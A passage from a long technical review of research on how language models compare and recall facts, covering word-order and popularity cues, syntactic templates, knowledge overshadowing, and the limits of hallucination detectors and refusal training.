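Order may rank first in this table partly because it is the only cue researchers can measure exactly. Page views and embeddings are rough stand-ins for a model's training text, and a rough measure makes an effect look weaker than it is. Lehmann and colleagues point out that the ratios are also hard to compare between models. A gain of 20 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.5 from a starting point of 40%, but only 1.29 from 70%.

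The popularity effect looks like an inference from fame to size, because models had to name the smaller entity in half of the prompts. If a model always named the more famous of two rivers, and that river was the longer one, it would be right when asked for the longer river and wrong when asked for the shorter, so the two effects would roughly cancel.

### When models follow their own numbers

Lehmann and colleagues also tried to predict each model's choices from the cues alone. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, using popularity, co-occurrence and a constant preference for one position. On average it predicted between 59% and 70% of a model's choices. For the smallest models this was better than predicting from the model's own numbers, but the comparison slightly favoured the regression, because the researchers fitted it to the choices and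 could not do the same with the numbers.

They then took the questions on which a model's numbers and the cues pointed to different answers, and compared those where the model followed its numbers with those where it followed the cues. Large models tended to follow their numbers when these were far apart, accurate and stable across wordings. For models in the 32-billion-parameter range, the gap between the two numbers was about 0.79 standard deviations larger (on a log scale) when the model followed them than when it followed the cues. At 1 billion parameters, the difference was only 0.04. The researchers conclude that larger models do better because they use their knowledge when it is reliable, even if that knowledge is no more accurate than a smaller model's.

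Models do show this pattern, but they don't need to select a strategy to produce it. Suppose a model judges which of two rivers is longer by scoring each as 2 × log₂(length), adding 0.5 to the river named first and picking the higher score. If the river named last is twice as long, it leads by 2 before the bonus and wins. If it is only 10% longer, it leads by 0.28 and loses. The same calculation makes length decide the answer when the lengths differ greatly and word order decide it when they are close. A larger model might give length more weight. Adding signals this way would also fit the account of recall as a sum of several weak signals.

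Order effects on close pairs also appear when the question isn't about facts. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked six models which of two school texts was easier to understand, then asked again with the texts in reverse order. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times for 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated far apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. The other five models also changed their answers more often on close pairs.

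### Writing the numbers down

Using invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed that models struggle to compare two recalled facts when they must answer immediately. Their models recalled people's attributes perfectly. But when asked which of two people had the higher-ranked attribute, out of 100 options, they scored barely above chance even after 2.5 million training examples. A model that could state everyone's birth month still failed to say whether the month was even. The models succeeded when they wrote the attribute down before judging it, but training on these written steps did not help them answer directly later.

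Models can fail to compare numbers even when the question supplies them, so recall isn't the only obstacle. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right 50% to 70% of the time. Two of them, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, almost always chose the number that came last. Yet a probe of the models' internal activity identified the larger number more than 90% of the time. The probe learned the task from examples, so its success shows only that the information was available inside the network. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, which suggests that they needed training to use that information.

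Thinking can help with factual questions in several ways, one of which is that it lets a model write the numbers down before answering. When Lehmann and colleagues turned on thinking in three Qwen3 models, pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points and internal consistency by nearly as much. The effect of all three cues fell to almost nothing in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, but order remained decisive in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

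Consistency still fell well short of 100%, sometimes for harmless reasons. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 m and Grand Colombier at 1,686 m. While reasoning about which was lower, it gave heights of about 1,482 m and 1,547 m and correctly chose Mount Davis, whose real height is 979 m. The choice counts as inconsistent because it contradicts the heights the model gave when asked directly, although those put the mountains in the wrong order.

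In other examples, the same model used surface cues in its thinking. When comparing two rivers, the Breg and the Krka, it took the Krka's famous waterfalls as a sign that it was longer. The Krka is longer, by 73 km to 49 km, but the argument would have been the same if it were shorter. In many cases the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to match.

### How the cues arise in training

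In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed comparisons through training, because tests of finished models cannot show where the cues come from. Their example is whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil covers 8.51 million km² and France about 552,000, but OLMo 2's training text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. Asking the question in both orders distinguishes the possible strategies.

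| Strategy | Answer to "France or Brazil?" | Answer to "Brazil or France?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the more frequent country | France | France |
| Name whichever comes first | France | Brazil |
| Name whichever comes last | Brazil | France |
| Compare the areas | Brazil | Brazil |

At regular points in training, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and fitted this regression to the answers:

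P(model picks the entity named first) = σ(a + b log(n₁/n₂) + c log(v₁/v₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are how many times each entity has appeared in the training text so far, v₁ and v₂ are their true values, such as areas, and σ is the S-shaped function used earlier. The constant a represents a preference for one position. When France comes first, the frequency term is +0.50 and the area term is −1.19 (in base-10 logarithms, before rescaling), so a large b favours France and a large c favours Brazil. The researchers judged how important each strategy was by how much worse the regression predicted the answers without its term.

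Researchers trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch, on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, and found three phases. A model first chooses the more frequent entity, then chooses by position, and finally compares the entities correctly. Models this small never reached the last phase on ordinary text alone, so the researchers added sentences that stated correct comparisons.

| Share of comparison sentences | What the model learned |
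| --- | --- |
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, then position for the rest of training |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then the correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then the correct comparison within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was almost the same in every case, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. The comparison sentences covered all the countries in the test, so the models might have memorised the pairs. In a separate run with 1% comparison sentences, the researchers held back a fifth of the pairs, and the correct strategy emerged about as strongly on the held-back pairs.

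Next they changed how often each country appeared. Natural text follows a Zipfian distribution, in which a few names are very common and most are rare. In their sample, the most common country had 165,998 mentions and the rarest had 26. When they selected passages so that all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. It nearly vanished when the comparison sentences were uniform too, and the correct comparison then appeared earliest. For people's birth years, the distribution in the comparison sentences mattered more than the distribution in ordinary text, perhaps because ordinary text rarely mentions most people.

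Chan and colleagues provide stronger evidence than the earlier work on co-occurrence because they changed the counts and retrained the models. However, selecting passages about rarely mentioned countries also changes what the text is about, so frequency may not be the only thing that differed.

To see whether the phases occur in ordinary pretraining, the researchers examined saved versions of four OLMo 2 models. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters went from relying on frequency to relying on position and stayed there. The 13-billion-parameter model began to compare areas correctly after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens. The researchers tested nine kinds of comparison, each in a "larger" and a "smaller" version, and frequency was the strongest influence on the largest model's earliest saved version in 15 of the 18 cases. At 84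 billion tokens, when asked which of two people was born more recently, that model chose the person named last in both orders for 72.5% of the pairs. The order of the phases mostly held, although some comparisons skipped a phase and the model never mastered others.

The regression uses true areas rather than the areas a model would give, so it can't show whether the 7-billion-parameter model lacked the facts or failed to use them. The results of Lehmann and colleagues suggest that failing to use them was at least part of the problem. The post-trained version was especially influenced by order, although answers based on its own numbers would have been better.

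### Is a cue a sensible fallback?

People use fame in the same way. According to the encyclopedia entry *Recognition heuristic*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer found in 2002 that when people were asked which of two cities was larger, they mostly chose the one they recognised. Americans and Germans each did better on the other country's cities than on their own, where recognition can't help someone who recognises every name.

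Lehmann and colleagues suggest that it may be rational for a model to fall back on cues when its numbers are unreliable. This is right in principle. If the cue and the numbers disagree and their errors are independent, the model should follow whichever is right more often. For rivers, fame is right 61% of the time, so a model should follow its numbers only if they order such pairs correctly more often than that. Vague figures for two rivers of similar length could easily do worse. For the elements, the more famous one is usually the lighter, so choosing it would be less accurate than guessing at random.

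Falling back on surface cues seems to have made the models less accurate. When the Qwen3 models answered without thinking and followed the cues against their own numbers, they were right less than half of the time. Since there are only two possible answers, their own numbers were right more than half of the time in these cases. Some of these choices came from word order, and fame alone may have been a more accurate cue.

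Word order is the hardest cue to defend, because the researchers asked every pair in both orders, so position carried no information about the answer. It still had more influence than fame did. When a model has nothing else to go on, always picking the first name is as accurate as guessing at random, but it makes the model contradict itself when the names are swapped. Frequency is a better guide for an untrained model, since countries that appear more often in OLMo 2's training text tend to be larger (a correlation of 0.62 on a logarithmic scale). But early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model also relied mainly on frequency in eight of the nine "smaller" versions of the question, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had no partial knowledge of sizes at that point.

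### Larger and newer models

Both studies tested models only up to 32 billion parameters. The closest test on commercial models is *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), which used 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. All 15 models reasoned step by step before answering yes or no. The researchers counted a pair as contradictory only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question.

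GPT-4o mini contradicted itself on 13.5% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on 0.04% (two pairs). The strict definition misses occasional contradictions, so the true rates are higher, but the difference between the models is large.

Models often gave the same answer to both versions of a question by changing the facts, for example by giving one film two different release dates. Rewording a question might simply lead a model to recall different facts. In other cases, the model kept the facts but changed its argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south" means little for places so far apart.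 More thinking did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often with a much larger thinking budget, because it answered questions that it had previously declined for lack of information.

These tests give little evidence about answers given without reasoning, where the cues were strongest in small models. In *Yuchi and colleagues'* number comparisons, GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time without reasoning, far more often than the small models. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports results on questions that require a model to combine two known facts and answer immediately, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right and Claude Opus 4 got 31%. A comparison also combines two facts, so the best recent models can probably make many, but far from all, of the comparisons that small models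 cannot.

Recent models still show order effects. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve. Swapping the options reversed 46.2% of Claude Sonnet 5's clear preferences and 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. These questions have no correct answer, so the models had no fact to pass over. If order mostly decides close cases, as the evidence from texts and rivers suggests, it should affect frontier models most when they compare obscure or nearly equal things without thinking first.

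## Can sentence form or a better-known fact displace the right answer?

Word order and fame can sway a model's comparison of two rivers, and similar cues can affect its answer to a question about a single fact. The model may respond to the form of the sentence instead of its meaning, or it may give the answer to a better-known question that resembles the one asked.

### Responding to the form of a sentence

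In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template but no meaning, and a model still answered "France".

To see how models learn such links, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. The facts covered 17 relations, such as country, occupation and genre, grouped into four domains. Each relation had its own template, which never named the relation. The country template, for example, might produce the statement that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France.

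They then tested the models with five versions of each template. The table shows accuracy with the fact's own template, then with a template from another domain.

| Version | Example for country facts | 1B | 7B | 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | X is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
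| Antonyms | X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Nonsense | X operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | A fundamental association exists between X and | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

In the first three rows, accuracy is about 90% with a template from the fact's own domain and mostly 40 to 50 points lower with one from another domain. Larger models were no less affected. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned a spurious correlation between syntax and domain, which can override meaning.

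The fall is real, but it is hard to call it an error, because the wording was neutral and only the template indicated which relation to complete. When a prompt about Catalonia used the template for what kind of thing something is, a model answered "province" instead of "Spain". The answer was marked wrong, although the model had followed the only clue it had learned in training.

Results on the nonsense prompts also suggest that grammar alone has little effect. These prompts keep the parts of speech but change the words, and the models did no better with the right template than with the wrong one. So the models probably learned familiar phrasing, including small words such as "is" and "to", and the nonsense question about Paris is not typical. The high scores on antonyms are less surprising given that lacking a detachment from France means nearly the same as being associated with it.

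The researchers also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. One task was to label the mood of tweets. They counted a template as in-domain for a tweet if the model labelled the tweet correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. With synonyms in the template, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% in-domain and 48% cross-domain, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

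This way of sorting creates much of the gap by itself, since a wording that has failed once is likely to fail again after a small change. The samples also look tiny, because GPT-4o mini's scores on this task are exactly what eight in-domain and nine cross-domain items could produce. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models. The link between form and subject also matters for safety training, because it can affect whether a model declines a harmful request.

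### True facts that a model rejects

Retraining experiments give better evidence that phrasing can displace a right answer. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its post-training data. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model replied that he did not invent it. It had learned to reject questions of this form from data that included about 250 questions about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with answers that rejected the premise.

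Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. The models rejected fewer real inventions when the researchers removed the examples or added questions about real inventions with ordinary answers, and they still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. The problem is therefore fairly simple to fix once developers know which examples cause it.

Commercial models make similar mistakes. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The researchers also ran an automated search for prompts that make models contradict the user without good reason. Haiku 4.5 did so on 52% of the prompts the search selected for it, GPT-5.1 on 23% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 9%. Ordinary users would see much lower rates, because the search keeps the prompts that are best at triggering contradictions.

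### Knowledge overshadowing

A better-known fact can displace a related one in much the same way. Zhang, Li and colleagues named this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), and in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) they tried to predict how often it happens. (A different Zhang led the earlier experiments on co-occurrence and invented capitals.) When Zhang and Li's team asked a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, because "machine learning" outweighed "African".

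They measure overshadowing by comparing two prompts that share most of their words but have different right answers, one common in training and one rare:

R = P(common answer | rare prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt)

If a model gives the common answer to 40% of the rare prompts and 80% of the common ones, R is 0.5. The researchers found that R depends on three variables:

- **Relative popularity (P)** is the number of training examples with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one.
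- **Relative length (L)** is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that sets the rare case apart. If one word out of seven does so, L is 7.
- **Model size (S)** is the number of parameters.

With the other two held constant, the law for popularity is

R = α log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Length and size follow the same form with their own constants. Going from 5 common examples per rare one to 10 therefore raises R by as much as going from 50 to 100. The law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and a share of answers cannot.

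The way models train can explain the effect of popularity. If there are 100 common examples for every rare one, a model that ignores the distinguishing word is still right 99% of the time, so using that word would improve its predictions only slightly. Popularity enters the law only as a ratio, so a fact with 1,000 mentions could be overshadowed by one with 100,000, even though 1,000 mentions would otherwise be plenty for learning it.

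Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random tokens, with popularity ratios from 2 to 100. They also fine-tuned models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on invented facts in ordinary English, and used the law they found with random tokens to predict the results. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the actual rate, which is good given how different the data were.

The relative length of the parts of a prompt is the easiest variable to change once a model has been trained. When asked about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. When the prompt included a longer description of the box, it gave 50%, the answer to the famous version, in which the cat starts out alive.

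### Does overshadowing get worse with size?

The claim that overshadowing increases with model size is surprising, since larger models recall more rare facts. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-token experiment with models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and measured overshadowing throughout training. In many runs, it rose to nearly 100% early and eventually fell to 0%. Larger models showed overshadowing sooner but also recovered from it faster.

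Huang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how the loss changes during training. Common examples dominate the loss at first, so the model learns them first. Rare examples then make up much of the remaining loss, and the model learns those next. Models learn invented biographies in a similar order, with population statistics before facts about individuals. Overshadowing may therefore be partly a stage of training, and a large model measured early would look worse than a small one. The stage of training may not fully explain the disagreement, though, because Zhang and colleagues say they trained their models to convergence.

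Recovery took longer with more data, so real pretraining may end while some rare facts are still overshadowed. Huang and colleagues used at most 26 million tokens, far too few to estimate how many facts would remain so.

Studies of real questions suggest that models often give a better-known answer in place of the right one. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer, and that 20% to 40% named something that appears with the question's subject more often than the right answer does. Like GPT-J's co-occurrence errors, these shares are hard to interpret because most alternatives to an obscure answer are better known.

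*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) keeps multiple-choice questions fixed and varies how popular the wrong options are, which causes large swings in accuracy. In one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less popular Marie de' Medici. But a model that was only guessing would also tend to choose famous names, so these swings do not show that a model knew the right answers.

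### Subtracting the better-known answer

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called CoDA, which changes how a model picks its next word and needs no retraining. It works as follows:

1. Remove parts of the prompt in turn and see how the probabilities of the next word change.
2. Find the part that the model seems to be neglecting, such as "African".
3. Score each plausible next word by log P(word | full prompt) − log P(word | prompt without that part), and choose the highest.

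Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 30% with "African" in the prompt and 40% without it. It gives Moustapha Cissé, a machine-learning researcher from Senegal, 10% with the word and 1% without it. Ordinary decoding chooses Bengio. CoDA gives Bengio a score of ln(0.30/0.40) ≈ −0.3 and Cissé a score of ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 2.3, so it chooses Cissé. The method considers only words that are already fairly likely, because otherwise a very improbable word could win just by becoming slightly less improbable. (It also has a separate rule for words that are plausible only with the full prompt.)

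CoDA raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% on questions about time that Zhang and colleagues designed to cause overshadowing, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it from 41.4% to 40.4%. On Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names, CoDA raised the model's accuracy from 8.5% to 26.8%. Results for Mistral 7B were similar. Both models are old and small, and neither had the reasoning training that newer models have.

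### Familiar conclusions

An earlier version of the problem appeared in tests of logical inference. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether one sentence followed from another. For example, "George Bush was the governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.

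McKenna and colleagues replaced the original premises with random ones, so that the conclusion almost never followed. They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true. The models wrongly said that the conclusion followed about twice as often when they considered it true. The researchers call this attestation bias, because the models favour statements attested in their training text.

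Names seem to trigger the memory. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of valid inferences with the original names, 66.5% when the researchers substituted rarely mentioned names, and 55.3% with frequently mentioned ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 85.0 when relying on familiarity would give the right answer and 10.8 when it would give the wrong one. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered changed little. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) tried to exploit the bias by having models generate true alternative examples and judge those as well.

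Newer models handle the original problem much better. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) had models label people's occupation, age and country from a text. When the text explicitly contradicted what a model remembered about a public figure, no model answered from memory. But when the text gave too little information, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation in 17.0% of cases and the remembered country in 6.8%. It never filled in either one for invented people. The correct answer in these cases is that the text doesn't give enough information, even though the remembered fact may well be true.

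### One account of these errors

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, try to explain all such errors with subsequence associations. A subsequence is any selection of tokens from a text in their original order, with or without gaps. Its association with an answer is

Ψ = log [ P(answer | prompt contains the subsequence) / P(answer) ]

In one example, a prompt describes a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*, and ends with "He is El". OLMo 7B completes the name as "Elton John", who wrote songs for the film but was born in England. Elvis Crespo would fit the description. If Elton John appeared in 1% of all answers and in 20% of answers to prompts containing "Lion King" and "El", Ψ would be ln 20, or about 3.

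If subsequences act independently, their associations with each answer add up, and the model gives the answer with the larger total. Sun and colleagues offer this sum as an intuition, since the assumption is unrealistic ("New" and "York" are hardly independent). The idea resembles the account of recall as a sum of weak signals. It is flexible enough to describe almost any error after the fact, so its value depends on what it predicts.

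The researchers searched for the half of a prompt most strongly linked to a false statement, then replaced everything else. Llama 70B still repeated the false statement 46.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% when the next-best method chose the half. For OLMo, whose training text is public, how often a subsequence of the prompt reproduced an error correlated at 0.72 with how often the error appeared in training documents containing that subsequence. These results are good evidence that many errors have a specific trigger that comes from the training data.

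### Displaced or never learned?

In all these cases, one part of the prompt predicted an answer so well in training that it outweighs the part that determines the right answer. This can happen whether or not the model has stored the right answer. The question about African researchers shows that Qwen neglected a word, but not whether it had stored a right answer, because nobody checked whether it could name such a researcher when asked a different question.

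Sun and colleagues distinguish errors in which a wrong association dominates from errors in which neither answer has a strong association, as with very rare facts. The second kind is consistent with the model never having learned the fact. The first kind does not prove that a fact was displaced, because a confident wrong guess from a surname, as with Ivan Volkov, is an error of the same kind. Showing displacement also requires evidence that the right answer has a strong association of its own.

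The most direct test is to remove the competing cue and ask again. If a model denies that Franklin invented the lightning rod but names him when asked who invented it, the model had the fact and the form of the first question displaced it. Failure on the second question is weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact, because the new wording may introduce another competing cue. Huang and colleagues instead tried to remove the competition inside the network. They cut connections in a model that gave the common answer, and it then gave the rare one. But they used the right answer to decide which connections to keep, which makes the result less convincing.

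CoDA can recover a displaced fact. If the model never learned the fact, CoDA will still favour names associated with "African", so the model's guess will be more plausible.

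## Can confidence or internal signals expose errors that come from correlations?

A language model with no basis for an answer usually spreads its probability over many answers and gives a different one each time. Researchers use signals like these to detect hallucinations without looking anything up. The signals are much weaker when a correlation makes the model favor one particular answer. Detectors then have to distinguish a confident guess from a recalled fact, and most of them do this badly.

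### What the detectors measure

Each common detector relies on an assumption about how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer.

| Detector | What it measures | Assumption about a model that doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found the tokens of its own answer | It gives its own words a low probability |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens | It hesitates between many tokens |
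| Self-consistency | The share of repeated samples that give the most common answer | Its answers vary |
| Stated confidence | The rating the model gives its answer when asked | It gives a low rating |
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of internal activity, trained on labelled right and wrong answers | Its internal activity looks different |

For an answer of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the first two measures are:

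perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

entropy = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens

A model that gives every token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1. If it gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the perplexity is about 1.6.

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

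An AUROC measured on one kind of question may not hold for another. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several scores computed from a model's internal states. On the most severe errors, the best score reached an AUROC of 0.92 for mathematics, but 0.75 for history and 0.65 for counting. The best layer to read also differed between mathematics and the other two subjects.

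### Why a well-calibrated model can be confidently wrong

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, but it can still make confident errors when a correlation is strong. Suppose there are 200 possible birthplaces, and surnames predict them with ρ = 0.9. As in the earlier example with 100 cities, the best guess about someone the model has never seen is right about 90% of the time. The table compares this case with one where surnames don't predict birthplace at all, assuming a perfectly calibrated model and one-token answers.

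| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the best guess is right | 0.5% | 90% |
| Perplexity of the best guess | 200 | 1.1 |
| Entropy | 7.6 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Probability that ten samples all agree | Almost 0 | 35% |

If the model guesses the birthplaces of 1,000 unseen people at ρ = 0.9, about 900 guesses are right and 100 are wrong, and it is 90% confident in every one. Neither a confidence threshold nor any other signal inside the model can separate the right guesses from the wrong ones, because the model never received the information that distinguishes the exceptions.

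One could still try to use confidence to distinguish guesses about unseen people from recalled facts. If the model is almost 100% confident in the facts it recalls, its confidence in guesses is about 10 percentage points lower at ρ = 0.9 and more than 99 points lower at ρ = 0. Ordinary variation in confidence can easily hide a 10-point gap.

### Detectors on invented people

Wang and colleagues measured this effect in the experiment with 20,000 invented people and controlled surnames. They trained small models like GPT-2 on 10,000 of the people, using 50 text templates for each, then fine-tuned the models on 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 people. To test the detectors, they asked for the birthplaces of both 2,000 people from the training data and new people made by changing the middle names.

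Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but all of them got worse as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most were of little use. When asked about the new people, the models also gave the birthplace associated with the surname more often as ρ rose. The detectors deteriorated in the same way when the researchers repeated the test with SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model that they trained further on a mixture of web text and the invented biographies.

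The new people in this test have no true birthplace, so every answer about them counts as a hallucination, however reasonable the guess. The test therefore measures whether a detector can tell known people from unknown ones, not whether it can tell true statements from false ones. If the new people were real and followed the same pattern, about 90% of the guesses would be true at ρ = 0.9. The result is still important, because someone who asks about a particular person needs to know whether the answer is a guess.

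Wang and colleagues also found the same effect as with surnames when they made the wording of a question predict which attribute it asked about. Perplexity had an AUROC of nearly 1 without this correlation but became much less useful as the correlation strengthened. Most of the other detectors also got worse.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

In refusal training, the fine-tuning data includes questions that the model should decline to answer. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people, with "I don't know" as the correct response. They then measured accuracy on 5,000 known people and the refusal rate on 5,000 unknown ones. The names in both groups came from the same distribution, so the model could not learn to decline certain names.

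Stronger correlations made the models decline fewer questions about unknown people and answer fewer questions correctly about known people. Increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help.

A closer analysis of a mid-sized model found that it almost never gave false answers about known people. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from declining questions about them. This fits the overlap in confidence. If the model can't reliably tell known and unknown people apart, any rule for when to decline will reject some facts the model could recall and let some guesses through. Training the model to decline questions about some attributes also had almost no effect on the others. For example, a model that had learned to decline questions about unknown people's employers would still answer questions about their universities.

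A tenfold range of model sizes is too narrow to show that scale never helps. DeepSeek V3 is more than 600 times as large as the largest model in the refusal experiments. Commercial developers also use far more varied refusal data than a few templates about invented people. But a larger model would still lack information about people absent from its training data. It could only become better at detecting that they are unfamiliar.

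### The same detectors on real questions

Researchers can't set ρ for a finished commercial model, so Wang and colleagues used co-occurrence in Wikipedia as a stand-in. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B the SimpleQA questions ten times each and took the most common answer. For the entities in the question and in that answer, they calculated the Jaccard similarity:

J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention at least one)

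When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has a J of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the correct one. Adve's own name also appears more often with the wrong answer (0.0006 against 0.0002).

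The researchers divided the answers into five groups by J. Stated confidence and self-consistency rose with co-occurrence. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, the AUROC of perplexity, entropy, an attention-based score and linear probes fell steadily as J rose, and most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the highest J.

The rise in confidence is weak evidence of a problem, because co-occurrence is also high for well-known true facts, and a model should be confident in those. The fall in AUROC is better evidence, because AUROC compares right and wrong answers within the same group. But the groups may differ in other ways, such as the kind of answer the questions ask for. Wang and colleagues observed co-occurrence but did not change it, so these results can't show that co-occurrence caused the detectors to fail.

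Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, but only through stated confidence and self-consistency, because they could not access the models' internal states through the commercial interfaces. Their abstract concludes that existing detection methods "fundamentally fail" in the presence of spurious correlations. The evidence supports this conclusion much better for small models with strong, controlled correlations than for GPT-5.

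### A theorem about confidence

Wang and colleagues also proved that confidence must fail as a detector in a simplified setting. Each example is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In some regions, which cover a share of about ρ, the label follows the region 99% of the time. Elsewhere it is a coin toss, so a model can get those labels right only by memorising them. The best prediction for a point in a region where +1 is the usual label is the average label there:

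f\*(x) = 0.99 × (+1) + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

The detector flags an answer as a hallucination if the absolute value of the model's output is below a threshold τ. The theorem covers kernel regression, which predicts labels from the similarity between examples, when it fits every training example and still generalises well. With enough training data, its output for unseen points in the correlated regions approaches 0.98 or −0.98. With any threshold below 0.98, the detector therefore accepts these guesses, including the 1% that are wrong.

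A model can avoid this by treating every example as unrelated to the others. Its output is then close to zero for anything it hasn't seen, which makes hallucinations easy to detect, but it has learned nothing that applies to new examples. The theorem describes a real tension, because generalisation makes a model both useful on new cases and confident about them.

However, the theorem extends to neural networks only in the limit of very wide layers, which practical language models only loosely resemble. It also does not cover thresholds between 0.98 and 1. A model that fits its training data exactly outputs +1 or −1 for those examples, so in this idealised setting a threshold of 0.99 would separate them from unseen ones. Such a small gap would probably be too fragile to use in practice. More importantly, the theorem covers only the confidence of the prediction, and a network could separately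 represent whether the subject appeared in its training data.

### Signals that a name is unfamiliar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals of this kind in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

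Across all four entity types, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the main known-entity feature was activated by "Michael Jordan" and the film title *12 Angry Men*. The main unknown-entity feature was activated by the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

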